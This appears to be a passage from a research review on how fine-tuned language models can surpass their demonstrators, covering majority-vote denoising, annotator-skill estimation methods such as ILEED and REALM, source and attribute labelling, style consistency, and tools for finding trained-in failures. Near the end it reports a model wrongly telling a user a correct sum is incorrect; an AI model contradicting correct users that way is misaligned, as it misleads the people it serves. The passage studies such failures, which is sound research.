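In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguished three ways a model can outdo its demonstrators. They built a network of about 54,500 facts, such as who governs a place or where someone died, and gave everything in it a fictional name so that no model could already know the answers. They then trained models on paragraphs that simulated demonstrators wrote about the network, and tested how many facts the models could complete correctly.

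Denoising is the vote described above. In an experiment, each demonstrator knew a fixed share of the facts and held a random wrong answer for each of the rest, such as the wrong country. GPT-2, a small model, was trained on 100 demonstrators who each knew only 20% of the facts. It got more than 80% right near temperature zero, but close to 20% at temperature 1.

On a typical fact, about 20 of the 100 demonstrators give the right answer, and the other 80 give a variety of wrong ones. The right answer is the most common one only if there are many possible wrong answers. With four options, the 80 wrong answers would average about 27 per wrong option, so at least one wrong option would be more common than the right one.

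How well a model trained on several demonstrators performs depends on which questions each one answers. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's, and the test has equal numbers of both. Each scores 60%. If they are equally likely to answer every training question, the model also scores 60% at temperature 1. But if each writes 80% of the training answers in their own field, the model scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% at the same temperature, which is higher than either demonstrator. If each wrote 20% of the training answers in their own field, it would score 42%.

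Abreu and colleagues proved a condition for this. For two demonstrators, a and b, transcendence at temperature 1 requires

average over x of [(rₓ(a) − rₓ(b)) × (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

Here rₓ(a) is the reward for a on prompt x. The product is positive when the better demonstrator on a prompt is also more likely to have answered it. In the example where each demonstrator writes 80% of the answers in their own field, the product is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for both kinds of question. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If the lawyer were better at everything and wrote most of the answers, the condition would hold, but the model would still do worse than the lawyer alone.

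In an experiment by Abreu and colleagues, each demonstrator knew 1% or 10% of all the facts, concentrated in certain fields. The experiment varied how closely the demonstrators kept to what they knew. With enough demonstrators, the models reached near-perfect accuracy, and accuracy rose as the demonstrators wrote less outside their fields.

Even at the loosest setting, a demonstrator was five times as likely to write down a fact from a field they knew perfectly as one from a field they didn't know at all. Abreu and colleagues present selection as the remedy when non-specialists share a misconception, but the errors they describe are again random substitutions, so denoising probably contributed to the result. Suppose one specialist and 99 non-specialists could write about a fact, and the specialist is five times as likely to do so as each of the others. If all 99 share a misconception, it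 would appear about 20 times as often as the truth. A developer who knows who wrote each answer could instead give more weight to the skilled demonstrators.

Generalization means answering questions that no demonstrator could. One demonstrator might know who wrote a film's screenplay and another which award that writer won, but neither can say which award the film's writer received. Abreu and colleagues trained a Llama model with a billion weights on single facts, plus 80,000 two-step facts that each fell within one demonstrator's field. On two-step facts that crossed fields, the model got 34% right, compared with 20% for a shortcut that guesses without combining the facts. Wording the single facts in more varied ways raised this to 37%. Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to over 60%, because each step was then a fact that at least one demonstrator knew.

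The theory is weaker for generalization than for the other two. Abreu and colleagues show that a learner biased toward simple solutions will combine facts once the two-step training examples outnumber the single facts by some margin, because memorizing all the examples would then take more storage. Their largest training set had 80,000 two-step examples and about 54,500 single facts, which should be enough unless the required margin is very large, but the model still failed on two thirds of the questions. Real models evidently don't follow this bias as closely as is assumed in the proof.

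### Independent and shared errors

Denoising depends on demonstrators making different mistakes, and language models often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a separate leaderboard of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company tended to agree more, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

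Developers who collect demonstrations from several teacher models will get fewer errors if the teachers are more accurate, but the remaining errors are more likely to coincide, and sampling at low temperature will then reinforce them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Some of the shortfall probably comes from giving weaker models an equal vote. The votes were also among finished models, so they don't directly test a model trained on those models' answers.

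Human demonstrators can share errors too, especially if they work from the same guidelines, as PLLuM's annotators did. Guidelines make answers more consistent, but everyone who follows them repeats any mistakes they contain.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested whether training favours correct answers when incorrect ones are equally common. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared twice, once solved correctly and once incorrectly. In one set the errors were random, and in another they followed a single false rule for each type of problem. In both cases, a model that exactly reproduced the mixture would give the correct solution half the probability.

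After training with random errors, a model with 86 million weights gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability it split between that solution and every error the random process could have produced. With the false rule, the share was 48.8%, and Krestnikov attributes the small shortfall from 50% to differences in length. When the models always chose the most likely next token, they solved 52.8% of problems after training on random errors and 35.5% after training on the false rule. The three smaller models did not give correct solutions more probability than errors on this set. Krestnikov had earlier argued that models favor whichever set of answers has the simpler rule, but withdrew that claim when further controls didn't support it.

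Wrong answers can also vary without being independent. In a further test, they varied between problems but depended on one digit in the question. In models with 418 million to 3 billion weights, the correct solution's share fell to between 43% and 45%. The models may have learned the pattern of errors, or may only have become less sure of the right answer. Either way, wrong answers that differ from one another will not necessarily cancel out.

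### What carries over to open-ended answers

The mixture formula and the limit at temperature 1 are proved for idealized models. Researchers have demonstrated denoising in chess and with fictional facts, but selection and generalization only with fictional facts. The claim that a chat assistant surpasses its annotators in the same way is still an extrapolation. In the closest test, Zhang and colleagues lowered the temperature of several ordinary language models on SQuAD 2.0, a set of reading-comprehension questions, and the models' scores improved. But the answers are short phrases, and the researchers had no scores for the people who wrote the models' training text.

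Longer answers raise a further problem, because a language model chooses tokens, and a vote on each token is not a vote on the answer. Suppose demonstrators respond to the question about Tanzania's capital in three ways:

| Response | Share of demonstrators |
|---|---|
| "Dodoma" | 40% |
| "The capital is Dar es Salaam" | 35% |
| "The capital is Dodoma" | 25% |

Altogether, 65% of the responses are right. Near temperature zero, however, the model starts with "The", as 60% of the demonstrators did. That 60% consists of 35% who answered Dar es Salaam and 25% who answered Dodoma, so the model always gives the wrong answer, Dar es Salaam. Even at temperature 0.5, its accuracy falls from 65% to 54%.

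Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proved that lowering the temperature of each token is not the same as raising the probability of each whole response to a power. Sharpening whole responses in this second way would fix the example above, because "Dodoma" is the most common single response. Karan and Du developed an approximate method for doing this and reported large gains in reasoning. However, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, trained models to match the sharpened distribution more closely and found that sharpening beat ordinary low temperature only when the base model already suited the task.

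Voting on whole responses also fails when people word the same answer differently. If the 65% who are right split evenly among three wordings, each wording gets about 22% of the vote, and the single wrong response wins with 35%. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found evidence of this problem in self-consistency, a method that samples several solutions and picks the most common final answer. Sharpening whole responses first lowered the score in seven of nine combinations of model and test, by up to 18.5 points, even though it could make a single sampled solution more likely to be correct.

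Self-consistency comes closer to a real vote because it groups responses by their conclusions. This is easy for maths problems with numerical answers and possible for programs, which software can run and compare. Two good emails or essays are unlikely to match, so someone has to decide which differences matter. Yang and colleagues describe methods that ask a language model to pick the most consistent response or that measure how similar whole responses are. These methods can find a typical essay, which isn't necessarily a good one.

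The demonstrators may also disagree without any of them being wrong. If 60% prefer one style of email and 40% another, sampling at temperature 0.5 changes the split to 69% and 31%, and sampling at a temperature near zero removes the second style altogether. This sharpening can remove errors when the question is factual, but here it only reduces variety.

Matching the mixture may be the wrong goal. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, point out that a maths question can have millions of correct solutions that differ in method or wording, while a user needs only one. They consider the case where the rule for what counts as correct is fairly simple but demonstrators choose among correct answers in arbitrary ways. They prove that training by likelihood, as SFT does, can then fail to learn to answer new questions, even if every demonstration is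 correct. They also give a different procedure that does learn in this case, and the number of demonstrations it needs doesn't grow with the number of correct answers. These results are about an idealized learner and don't provide a recipe for training a chat assistant.

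## Estimating and using each demonstrator's skill

Ordinary fine-tuning gives a careless demonstrator as much influence per token as a careful one. A developer who knows who wrote each example can instead estimate each demonstrator's skill and give the weaker ones' examples less weight. Or the developer can keep all the data, label it by quality, and prompt the finished model for the highest-quality kind.

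### How much the annotator matters

Before instruction tuning became common, *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) showed that models pick up the habits of individual annotators. The study used three datasets of questions or sentences written by paid workers, a few of whom had written most of the examples. In OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, one of the 84 workers wrote 24%.

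The researchers trained BERT, a small language model of the time, with and without the writer's ID attached to each example. The ID raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, accuracy rose from 53.6% to 55.3%, which could be chance. An ID contains no information about the subject of a question, so it must have helped by pointing to the writer's habits. For instance, if a worker tends to make the right option the longest, a model given that worker's ID can learn to pick the longest option on their questions.

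BERT could often identify the writer from the text alone. Its scores, where 1 is perfect, were between 0.76 and 0.91 for the five most productive CommonsenseQA writers, but below 0.5 for the five most productive in MNLI.

Models also did worse on examples from some writers who were missing from the training data. On OpenBookQA, Geva and colleagues held out five groups of workers, and accuracy on each group's questions was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random sample of the same size. On the other two datasets, accuracy was lower for about half of the held-out groups.

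To test whether held-out workers simply wrote harder questions, the researchers moved a few of a held-out worker's questions into the training set. This should have made little difference if the questions were just hard, but accuracy on the worker's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. Accuracy barely changed on MNLI, which has about 400,000 examples and depends less on a few writers.

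These workers wrote questions. Writers' habits probably matter more in instruction tuning, because the model learns to reproduce the responses they write.

### Estimating skill from agreement

The classic way to estimate annotators' skill comes from the statisticians Dawid and Skene, who published it in 1979. It works when several people have answered the same questions:

1. Take the most common answer to each question as a first guess at the truth.
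2. Compare each annotator's answers with these guesses to estimate how often they make each kind of mistake.
3. Estimate the true answers again, giving more weight to the accurate annotators.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Suppose Ana is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and Ben and Carl are each right 60% of the time. Ana answers yes and the other two answer no. If the correct answer is yes, the chance of these three responses is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If the correct answer is no, the chance is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, yes is now 80% likely, although a majority vote would give no.

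The method needs several answers to each question, which most instruction-tuning prompts lack. Like voting, it also struggles with free text. If most annotators share a misconception, its first guess will be wrong, and it may rate the one person who knows the answer as unreliable.

### ILEED: estimating skill during imitation

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, avoided the need for repeated answers by estimating skill and training the model at the same time. Their method, ILEED, comes from imitation learning, in which robots and game-playing programs learn by copying demonstrators. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same idea to text. ILEED assumes that the chance of demonstrator i taking action a in situation s is

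P(a | s, i) = ρᵢ(s) × π(a | s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s)) / A

Here π is the ideal behaviour to be learned, A is the number of possible actions, and ρᵢ(s) is demonstrator i's skill in situation s, from 0 to 1. A demonstrator with skill 1 behaves ideally, and one with skill 0 picks actions at random. Training adjusts π and the skill estimates together to make the recorded actions as likely as possible. For a robot arm, whose movements vary continuously, low skill instead means a wider scatter around the ideal movement.

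ILEED beat the competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7% on average. The settings covered simple grid worlds, a robot arm and chess. In the robot task, six people operated an arm to place a square nut on a rod. An earlier project had sorted these people into three pairs by ability. The table shows the trained robot's success rate in percent.

| Operators in the training data | Ordinary imitation | ILEED |
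|---|---|---|
| Worse pair | 39.3 | 46.7 |
| Okay pair | 45.3 | 53.3 |
| Better pair | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Worse and okay | 55.3 | 59.3 |
| Worse and better | 73.3 | 77.3 |
| Okay and better | 74.0 | 77.3 |
| All six | 78.0 | 78.0 |

ILEED scored 4.8 points higher on average than ordinary imitation. It helped most within pairs of demonstrators with similar ability and not at all when the data included everyone, which is odd for a method that works by telling good demonstrators from bad. Noise may explain some of this, since each ILEED figure averages only three runs, but the gains could also come from something other than better estimates of skill.

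Beliaev and colleagues used chess to check the skill estimates themselves. They took endgames with only kings and pawns from about 10 million online games and sorted them into five groups by the player's rating. They gave ILEED each move's group but not the ratings. Its skill estimates still ranked the groups correctly, from 0.9207 for the weakest to 0.9329 for the strongest, although the top two were almost tied.

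In most of the experiments, letting skill vary by situation didn't help. It did help in a simulation with three specialists, each expert at one of three tasks and almost always acting at random in the other two. ILEED earned an average reward of 0.70, compared with 0.44 for the best specialist. When the specialists acted correctly at least half the time outside their own tasks, ILEED did slightly worse than the best of them.

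ILEED's main weakness is its assumption that unskilled people act at random. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, tested it on simulated robots with demonstrations from a fully trained controller and a half-trained one, whose mistakes followed a pattern. When the demonstrators' skill varied widely, ILEED did better than ordinary imitation on two robots and worse on two. The researchers' own method earned at least twice ILEED's reward on all four, but unlike ILEED, it could also practise in the simulator.

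Pan and colleagues' method sorts actions into two kinds according to which demonstrators tend to take them, without assuming that mistakes are random. The data alone doesn't show which kind is good, so the method sometimes gets them the wrong way round. To resolve this, the researchers asked an expert to check five actions, and found that checking one worked about as well. A developer who estimates skill without knowing any right answers should therefore check at least a few examples by hand.

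### REALM: learning skill from annotators' identities

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, brought the idea to language models. REALM works on tasks with a fixed set of K possible labels, such as multiple-choice questions, and needs to know only who gave each label. It assumes that

P(label) = b·p + (1 − b) / K

where p is the probability the model gives the label and b is the annotator's skill. An annotator with b = 0 guesses at random and is still right one time in K. With four options, b = 0.9 therefore means being right 92.5% of the time.

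Training adjusts the model and every annotator's b together to make the observed labels as likely as possible. It raises an annotator's b, and in effect their influence, when the model gives their label a probability above 1/K, and lowers both when the probability is below that.

The skill then controls how strongly each label affects the model. Compared with ordinary training, REALM multiplies the push towards a label by

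w = b·p / (b·p + (1 − b) / K)

This weight is the probability that the annotator knew the answer rather than guessed it. Suppose K is 4 and the model gives a label a probability of only 0.05. For an annotator with b = 0.9, the weight is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.025), or about 0.64. For one with b = 0.1, it is 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.225), or about 0.02. The first annotator can still change the model's answer, while the second has almost no effect.

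| Probability the model gives the label | Weight at b = 0.9 | Weight at b = 0.5 | Weight at b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.29 |

The weight also depends on the probability the model gives the annotator's label, so REALM discounts an expert's label most when the model most needs correcting. If the model is confidently wrong and gives the right label a probability of 0.01, even the annotator with b = 0.9 gets a weight of only 0.26.

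Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on four datasets with labels from real annotators. Two contain Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks or toxicity, one contains sentences from film reviews, and the fourth, GoEmotions, contains Reddit comments labelled by emotion. The table gives the accuracy of Flan-T5 models with 250 million weights. It includes majority voting and Dawid and Skene's method only where items have several labels.

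| Dataset | One label each: ordinary | One label each: REALM | All labels: ordinary | All labels: majority vote | All labels: Dawid and Skene | All labels: REALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks | 84.7 | 92.4 | 84.6 | 84.9 | 91.6 | 93.5 |
| Toxicity | 63.7 | 67.8 | 70.8 | 66.6 | 69.9 | 73.1 |
| Film reviews | 84.2 | 87.0 | 88.2 | 86.7 | 88.6 | 89.3 |
| GoEmotions | 62.1 | 62.5 | 61.3 | 61.6 | 60.6 | 61.5 |

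On the first three datasets, REALM was best in every comparison, including those with a larger model. It beat the best alternative by an average of 4.2 points when each item had one label and 1.6 points when the other methods could use several. GoEmotions was a control, because its 82 raters were trained and similarly skilled, so distinguishing between them could help little. On that dataset, all of REALM's results were within 0.4 points of the best alternative.

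For each dataset, the researchers used real annotators but kept only those who agreed most and least with the reference labels, such as 150 of each from the 4,048 who checked for personal attacks. This makes the differences in skill unusually large, so a developer with an ordinary group of annotators should expect smaller gains.

REALM also beat ordinary training in 152 of 162 tests with simulated annotators. Ghiasvand and colleagues report that the gain grew with model size, from 6.7 points for the smallest model to 17.3 for the largest in the hardest case with random errors. Most of this growth comes from PIQA, a test with two options per question. Two of the three simulated annotators were right only 10% of the time, so on PIQA they nearly always chose the wrong option. The largest model learned to do the same under ordinary training and scored 26%, compared with 76% under REALM. Without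 PIQA, the average gain rises only from 8.0 to 9.0 points.

REALM still helped when the unskilled annotators mostly chose the same wrong option, a case in which voting would fail. But the simulation picked that option by its position in the list, not its plausibility. Flan-T5 had also been trained on many language tasks, which probably helped it recognise the good labels. Errors would be much harder to detect if they came from a common misconception that the model had also learned.

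REALM doesn't yet apply to free-text demonstrations because it needs a fixed set of labels. Using the formula on each token doesn't solve this, because random guessing from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has a tiny chance of producing any one token. Even an annotator with b = 0.1 would get a weight of 0.998 for a token with probability 0.05, so REALM would discount almost nothing. The formula models bad work as random, but a weak demonstrator's email is usually fluent text that is vague, wrong or rude. Ghiasvand and colleagues suggest that a free-text version would need a better model of poor responses.

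### OpenChat: labelling data by source

Labelling the data avoids this problem because the developer doesn't need a formula for bad writing. *OpenChat* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) used about 70,000 conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT. GPT-4 wrote the replies in about 6,000 of them, and the weaker GPT-3.5 wrote the rest.

The researchers marked each conversation's source by naming the speakers "GPT4 User" and "GPT4 Assistant" in the GPT-4 conversations and "GPT3 User" and "GPT3 Assistant" in the GPT-3.5 ones. They also gave each GPT-3.5 conversation a tenth of the weight of a GPT-4 conversation in training. There were about ten times as many GPT-3.5 conversations, so the two sources had roughly equal influence overall. When people used the finished model, the software always added the GPT-4 names.

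Source labels let the model learn a separate distribution for each source instead of only the mixture. The model can still learn from both sources the things they share, such as facts or how to follow a conversation.

To test each part, the researchers trained versions of Llama 2 13B with and without the labels and weights. The scores are win rates against older OpenAI models, with a tie counting as half a win.

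| Training | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | Vicuna-bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels and weights (OpenChat) | 89.5 | 57.5 | 85.0 | 77.3 |
| Labels only | 89.1 | 52.8 | 80.0 | 74.0 |
| Weights only | 79.1 | 38.1 | 64.4 | 60.5 |
| Ordinary training on everything | 78.6 | 33.1 | 46.3 | 52.7 |
| Ordinary training, GPT-4 conversations only | 85.8 | 33.4 | 84.4 | 67.9 |
| Ordinary training, GPT-3.5 conversations only | 76.5 | 16.9 | 35.0 | 42.8 |

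Adding the labels to ordinary training raised the average by 21 points, while adding the weights without the labels raised it by 8. The finished model also did much worse when the prompt contained the GPT-3.5 label, so it had learned to write differently for each label.

OpenChat's lead over a model trained on only the GPT-4 conversations, with the GPT-3.5 ones discarded, is less clear. The paper reports an average of 64.5 for that model, but the model's three scores average 67.9. Most of OpenChat's lead comes from MT-Bench, where it scored 24 points higher. It led by 3.7 and 0.6 points on the other two tests.

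Language models judged the answers in all three tests, and they may have scored answers higher for resembling GPT-4's. However, OpenChat was also the only fine-tuned model of its size in the comparison to beat the base model on AGIEval, a set of exam questions with right answers.

### SteerLM: labelling each response

A source label treats every GPT-4 reply as good and every GPT-3.5 reply as worse. SteerLM, which Nvidia researchers introduced in 2023, labels each response instead. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, describe four steps:

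1. Have people rate some responses on several attributes, and train a model to predict the ratings.
2. Use that model to rate every response in the training data.
3. Fine-tune a base model on the data, with each response's ratings included as part of the input.
4. Optionally, sample new responses from the fine-tuned model and use them for more training.

For *HelpSteer*, about 200 annotators rated 37,120 responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The researchers trained the predictor on these ratings and others from OpenAssistant, including ratings for humour and toxicity. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on labelled OpenAssistant conversations and skipped the fourth step because that step helped little. To use the model, they requested a 4 for every attribute except creativity, humour and toxicity, which they set to 0.

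The labelled model scored 7.54 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.29 for a model trained on the same conversations without labels. Part of the gain may come from length, since GPT-4 was the judge and may favour longer responses. Requesting maximum verbosity raised the average response from 604 to 1,193 characters. But the score also rose from 0.493 to 0.561 on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions using questions with known correct answers.

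Using several labels lets a user change each one separately. Raising the requested verbosity increased the average length from 422 to 1,125 characters. Raising the requested complexity had a weaker effect, increasing the estimated school reading level only from 8.5 to 9.1.

However, the model's responses may not have the requested ratings. *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that the original training never checks whether they do. Its updated version of SteerLM has the model write several responses and trains it towards those that better match the requested ratings. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), another version of SteerLM drifted far from its starting model and produced responses with very high perplexity, though that version differed from the original in its data and training. Researchers still use the idea as a point of comparison. *Steerable by Design*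 (2026), for example, includes a model trained with a list of attributes and levels at the start of each prompt.

### Learning which sources are reliable

A model can also learn by itself to rely more on some sources than others. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) showed this with made-up nicknames for 4,000 famous people. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion weights, in two stages.

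In the first stage, the data included definitions, such as "xyz" means Cleopatra, and answered questions, such as what xyz did for a living. Each definition began with one of two random strings, or tags. Definitions with one tag always matched the answers, and definitions with the other never did. In the second stage, the data contained only new definitions, all correct, each starting with one of the same two tags.

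The researchers then asked the model about the new nicknames. It answered better when the definition had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent. The second stage had no questions, so nothing in it rewarded this difference. The first stage had changed how much the model learned from each source.

The effect grew with model size and first became noticeable at a billion parameters. It weakened with larger training batches, but so did the model's overall performance. When a tag was right only half the time, the model stopped treating the two differently.

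When asked directly who a nickname stood for, the model did best on definitions with a third tag that it had never seen before. This complicates the idea that it learned to rely on the good source. In this test, it may mainly have learned to disregard the unreliable tag. That ranking didn't hold when Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained on both stages together, and they have no firm explanation for either the main effect or this exception.

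These experiments all used artificial data, so they don't show that a chat model will learn which annotators to rely on. Ordinary instruction-tuning data doesn't identify the writer of each example, although BERT's success at recognising annotators suggests that style could serve as a tag. The effect could also do harm, because it depends on how well a source fits the rest of the data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widely repeated conspiracy theories could make an unreliable source look reliable.

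### Comparison with filtering

All these methods compete with the simpler option of filtering out weak examples, whether by score or by source.

| Approach | What the developer needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | A quality score or a known good source | Loses anything useful in the discarded examples |
| Estimating skill (Dawid and Skene, ILEED, REALM) | Annotators' identities; for Dawid and Skene, also several labels per item | Can discount experts who disagree with the majority or the model |
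| Source labels (OpenChat) | The source of each example and which source is better | Ignores differences in quality within a source |
| Attribute labels (SteerLM) | Human ratings to train a predictor | Passes on the predictor's mistakes, and the model may not follow the labels |

Another drawback of labels is that the model also learns to produce the poor responses, so anyone who can change the labels can ask for them.

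When a model is trained in the ordinary way, discarding the weaker demonstrators' work can help or hurt. The robot succeeded 78% of the time after training on all six operators' demonstrations, but only 66% after training on those of the two best. In the OpenChat experiment, discarding the GPT-3.5 conversations raised the chat model's average score from 52.7 to 67.9. The amount of good data left may explain the difference. The best operators had provided only 100 demonstrations, while GPT-4 had written replies for about 6,000 conversations, six times as many examples as LIMA used. When good data is scarce, discounting or labelling the rest is likely to be more useful than deleting it.

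Ghiasvand and colleagues did not compare REALM with dropping the annotators it rated lowest, so it isn't clear how much its gradual discounting adds. For free text, a developer could try estimating skill on a related task with fixed labels. For example, a method like REALM could be applied to the ratings that OpenAssistant's volunteers gave one another to estimate how reliable each rater was. Using those estimates to weight the same people's writing would also assume that good judges of answers are good at writing them, which isn't necessarily true.

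## When demonstrators and datasets differ in style

OpenChat's developers labelled each conversation by source so the model could learn when to use each style. Most training sets have no such labels, although they mix writing by people and models with very different styles. What a model learns from the mix depends on whether anything in the prompt predicts the style of the answer.

Suppose half the answers in a training set are plain paragraphs and half are bullet points. If both halves have similar prompts, the model learns to use each style half the time, and users can't tell which they will get. If the bulleted answers mostly follow prompts that contain the word "please", the model learns to use bullet points when it sees that word. In the mixture formula, the weight on each demonstrator, g(i|x), is the same for every prompt in the first case but depends on an irrelevant feature of the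 prompt in the second.

### SCAR and consistent style

*SCAR* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2024) stud1es whether answers in a consistent style make better training data. It divides style into linguistic form and instructional surprisal. Linguistic form is how an answer presents its content, including sentence structure, punctuation, linking words and layout. Instructional surprisal is how unexpected the content is, given the prompt. For example, when asked for a sorting algorithm, GPT-3.5 reliably offers a standard one such as merge sort, while people suggest anything from the standard ones to Stooge sort, which is very slow.

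To vary the two elements separately, the researchers used three kinds of answer to each prompt. The first was written by a person, on Stack Exchange or for *LIMA*. For the second, a chat model rewrote the human answer, changing its form but keeping its content. For the third, the chat model answered without seeing the human answer. They trained Code Llama 7B on 944 coding examples of each kind and Llama 3 8B on 407 general ones. The table shows results for two of the three chat models. Quality is the average of GPT-4's ratings for helpfulness and correctness.

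| Source of the answers | Coding: quality | Coding: problems solved (%) | General: quality | General: wins against GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.5 | 26.6 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| GPT-3.5, rewriting | 3.6 | 29.8 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| GPT-3.5, direct | 3.4 | 31.0 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama 2 13B, rewriting | 2.7 | 26.6 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Llama 2 13B, direct | 1.8 | 26.4 | 3.4 | 6.2 |

GPT-3.5's answers were about as good as the human ones but trained better models, so something other than quality must have helped. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to consistency. Having GPT-3.5 rewrite the human answers made their form more uniform, and having it answer directly also made the content more predictable.

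The general results have other possible explanations. Direct answers were also more predictable on average, with a mean perplexity of 2.5 for GPT-3.5's answers and 4.4 for people's, as measured by Llama 3 8B, the same model that the researchers trained. The benefit could therefore come from a better fit to the student, as with GRAPE. An LLM judge decided the wins, and training on the worst answers in the table produced the most wins, so the judge may have favored the chat models' style. Testing answers in a uniform but unfamiliar style would help separate these explanations.

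The coding results are more informative, because a program either passes its tests or fails. Rewriting the human answers with GPT-3.5 raised the share of problems solved by 3.3 points and left mean perplexity almost unchanged, which suggests that uniform form helped. But the gain disappeared when the training data grew to 10,000 Stack Exchange examples. Models trained on the human answers and on the rewritten answers both solved about 31.7% of problems, while those trained on the direct answers solved 35.1%.

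Quality also mattered more in the larger set. Llama 2 13B's direct coding answers were poor, yet training on 944 of them worked about as well as training on human answers. With 10,000 examples, the trained model scored only 25.1%. A few hundred examples may mostly teach a model how to present an answer, which is easier to learn from a consistent style. In the larger set, that consistency did not make up for thousands of wrong answers.

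### Ranking answers by consistency

Li and colleagues then built SCAR, a small scoring model that picks consistent answers from a large pool. They trained it on prompts with all three kinds of answer, so that direct answers would score above rewritten ones and rewritten ones above human ones. For each pair, the penalty is

max(0, α − R(more consistent answer) + R(less consistent answer))

Here R is the score and α is the margin by which the first answer's score should exceed the second's. If α is 1 and the scores are 2.0 and 1.4, the penalty is 0.4. A pair counts only if both answers pass a quality threshold, so that SCAR doesn't learn to reward answers that are uniform but wrong. The developer scores every example in the pool and keeps the top few per cent.

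SCAR scores answers one at a time, even though consistency is a property of a set. It learns to recognize answers that resemble a particular chat model's usual output, so the examples it keeps are consistent with one another.

In two comparisons, models trained on the selected subsets outscored those trained on the full data. OLMo 7B won 3.9% of comparisons with GPT-4 after training on 320,000 examples from Tülu 2, 5.6% after training on the 5,000 that SCAR ranked highest, and 4.1% with the top 2,500. StarCoder, a coding model with 15.5 billion weights, scored 37.9 with 13,000 examples and 40.1 with the top 2,500. In both cases, the full-data model was an official release, so its training settings may have differed.

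A comparison with random selection is fairer. On 20,000 human-written coding answers, SCAR's selections beat random ones of the same size by 1.0 to 1.7 points, averaged over four programming languages. In a pool written entirely by GPT-3.5, SCAR and the other methods typically differed by 1 to 3 points. Li and colleagues call this gain marginal and attribute it to the pool's having little variation in style to remove. But the gain is about as large as SCAR's lead over random selection on the human answers, so SCAR may be selecting for more than consistency.

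The quality threshold mattered most when Llama 2 13B wrote the answers for training SCAR. Without the threshold, SCAR selected examples that were consistent but wrong or unhelpful, and the resulting models were much worse. When better chat models wrote the answers, removing the threshold made little difference.

Mixing teachers can also make reasoning less reliable. In *Falcon-H1R*, Chaabane, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained a model on reasoning from several teachers across subjects such as maths and coding. Its output had higher entropy (it spread probability over more possible next tokens), and it scored lower than a model trained on the best single teacher. The researchers suspect that the teachers' reasoning styles conflicted. The other teachers may also have been worse, which would lower the scores even without a conflict.

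### Chunky post-training

If a cue predicts which style or behaviour the training data rewards, a model can learn to follow it instead of varying at random. The cue may have nothing to do with what the user wants. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces many odd failures to such cues. Developers assemble training data from separate datasets, or chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour. Each chunk also has incidental features, such as formal wording or a certain layout. When a feature occurs mostly in one chunk, the model can learn to respond to it with that chunk's behaviour.

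For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to "Is 5+8=13?" by calling the sum incorrect and then giving 13 as the correct answer. Something about the question triggered a tendency to contradict the user.

Murray and colleagues built two tools to study such failures. The first, SURF, searches for them in four steps:

1. A researcher describes a type of failure, such as contradicting a user who is right.
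2. A language model writes prompts that each combine up to five features from a long list, such as being in Russian or asking for a yes or no.
3. The model under test answers the prompts, and an LLM judge scores how badly each answer fails, from 0 to 100.
4. The software keeps the worst failures and uses their features more often in the next round.

A typical run has up to 20 rounds of about 360 prompts. SURF needs only a model's answers, so it works on commercial models.

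The second tool, TURF, traces a failure to the training data, so it needs a model whose data is public. A language model first lists ten features of every training prompt and ten of every response. Given a failure, TURF identifies the feature of the bad answer that best explains it, such as "contains extensive code", and finds the 1,000 most similar response features in the training data. It then counts how often each prompt feature occurs with them. The suspected trigger is the feature of the failing prompt with the highest count. TURF doesn't adjust the counts for how common each feature is in the whole dataset, so an experiment is needed to confirm the trigger.

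### False rules in the Tülu 3 data

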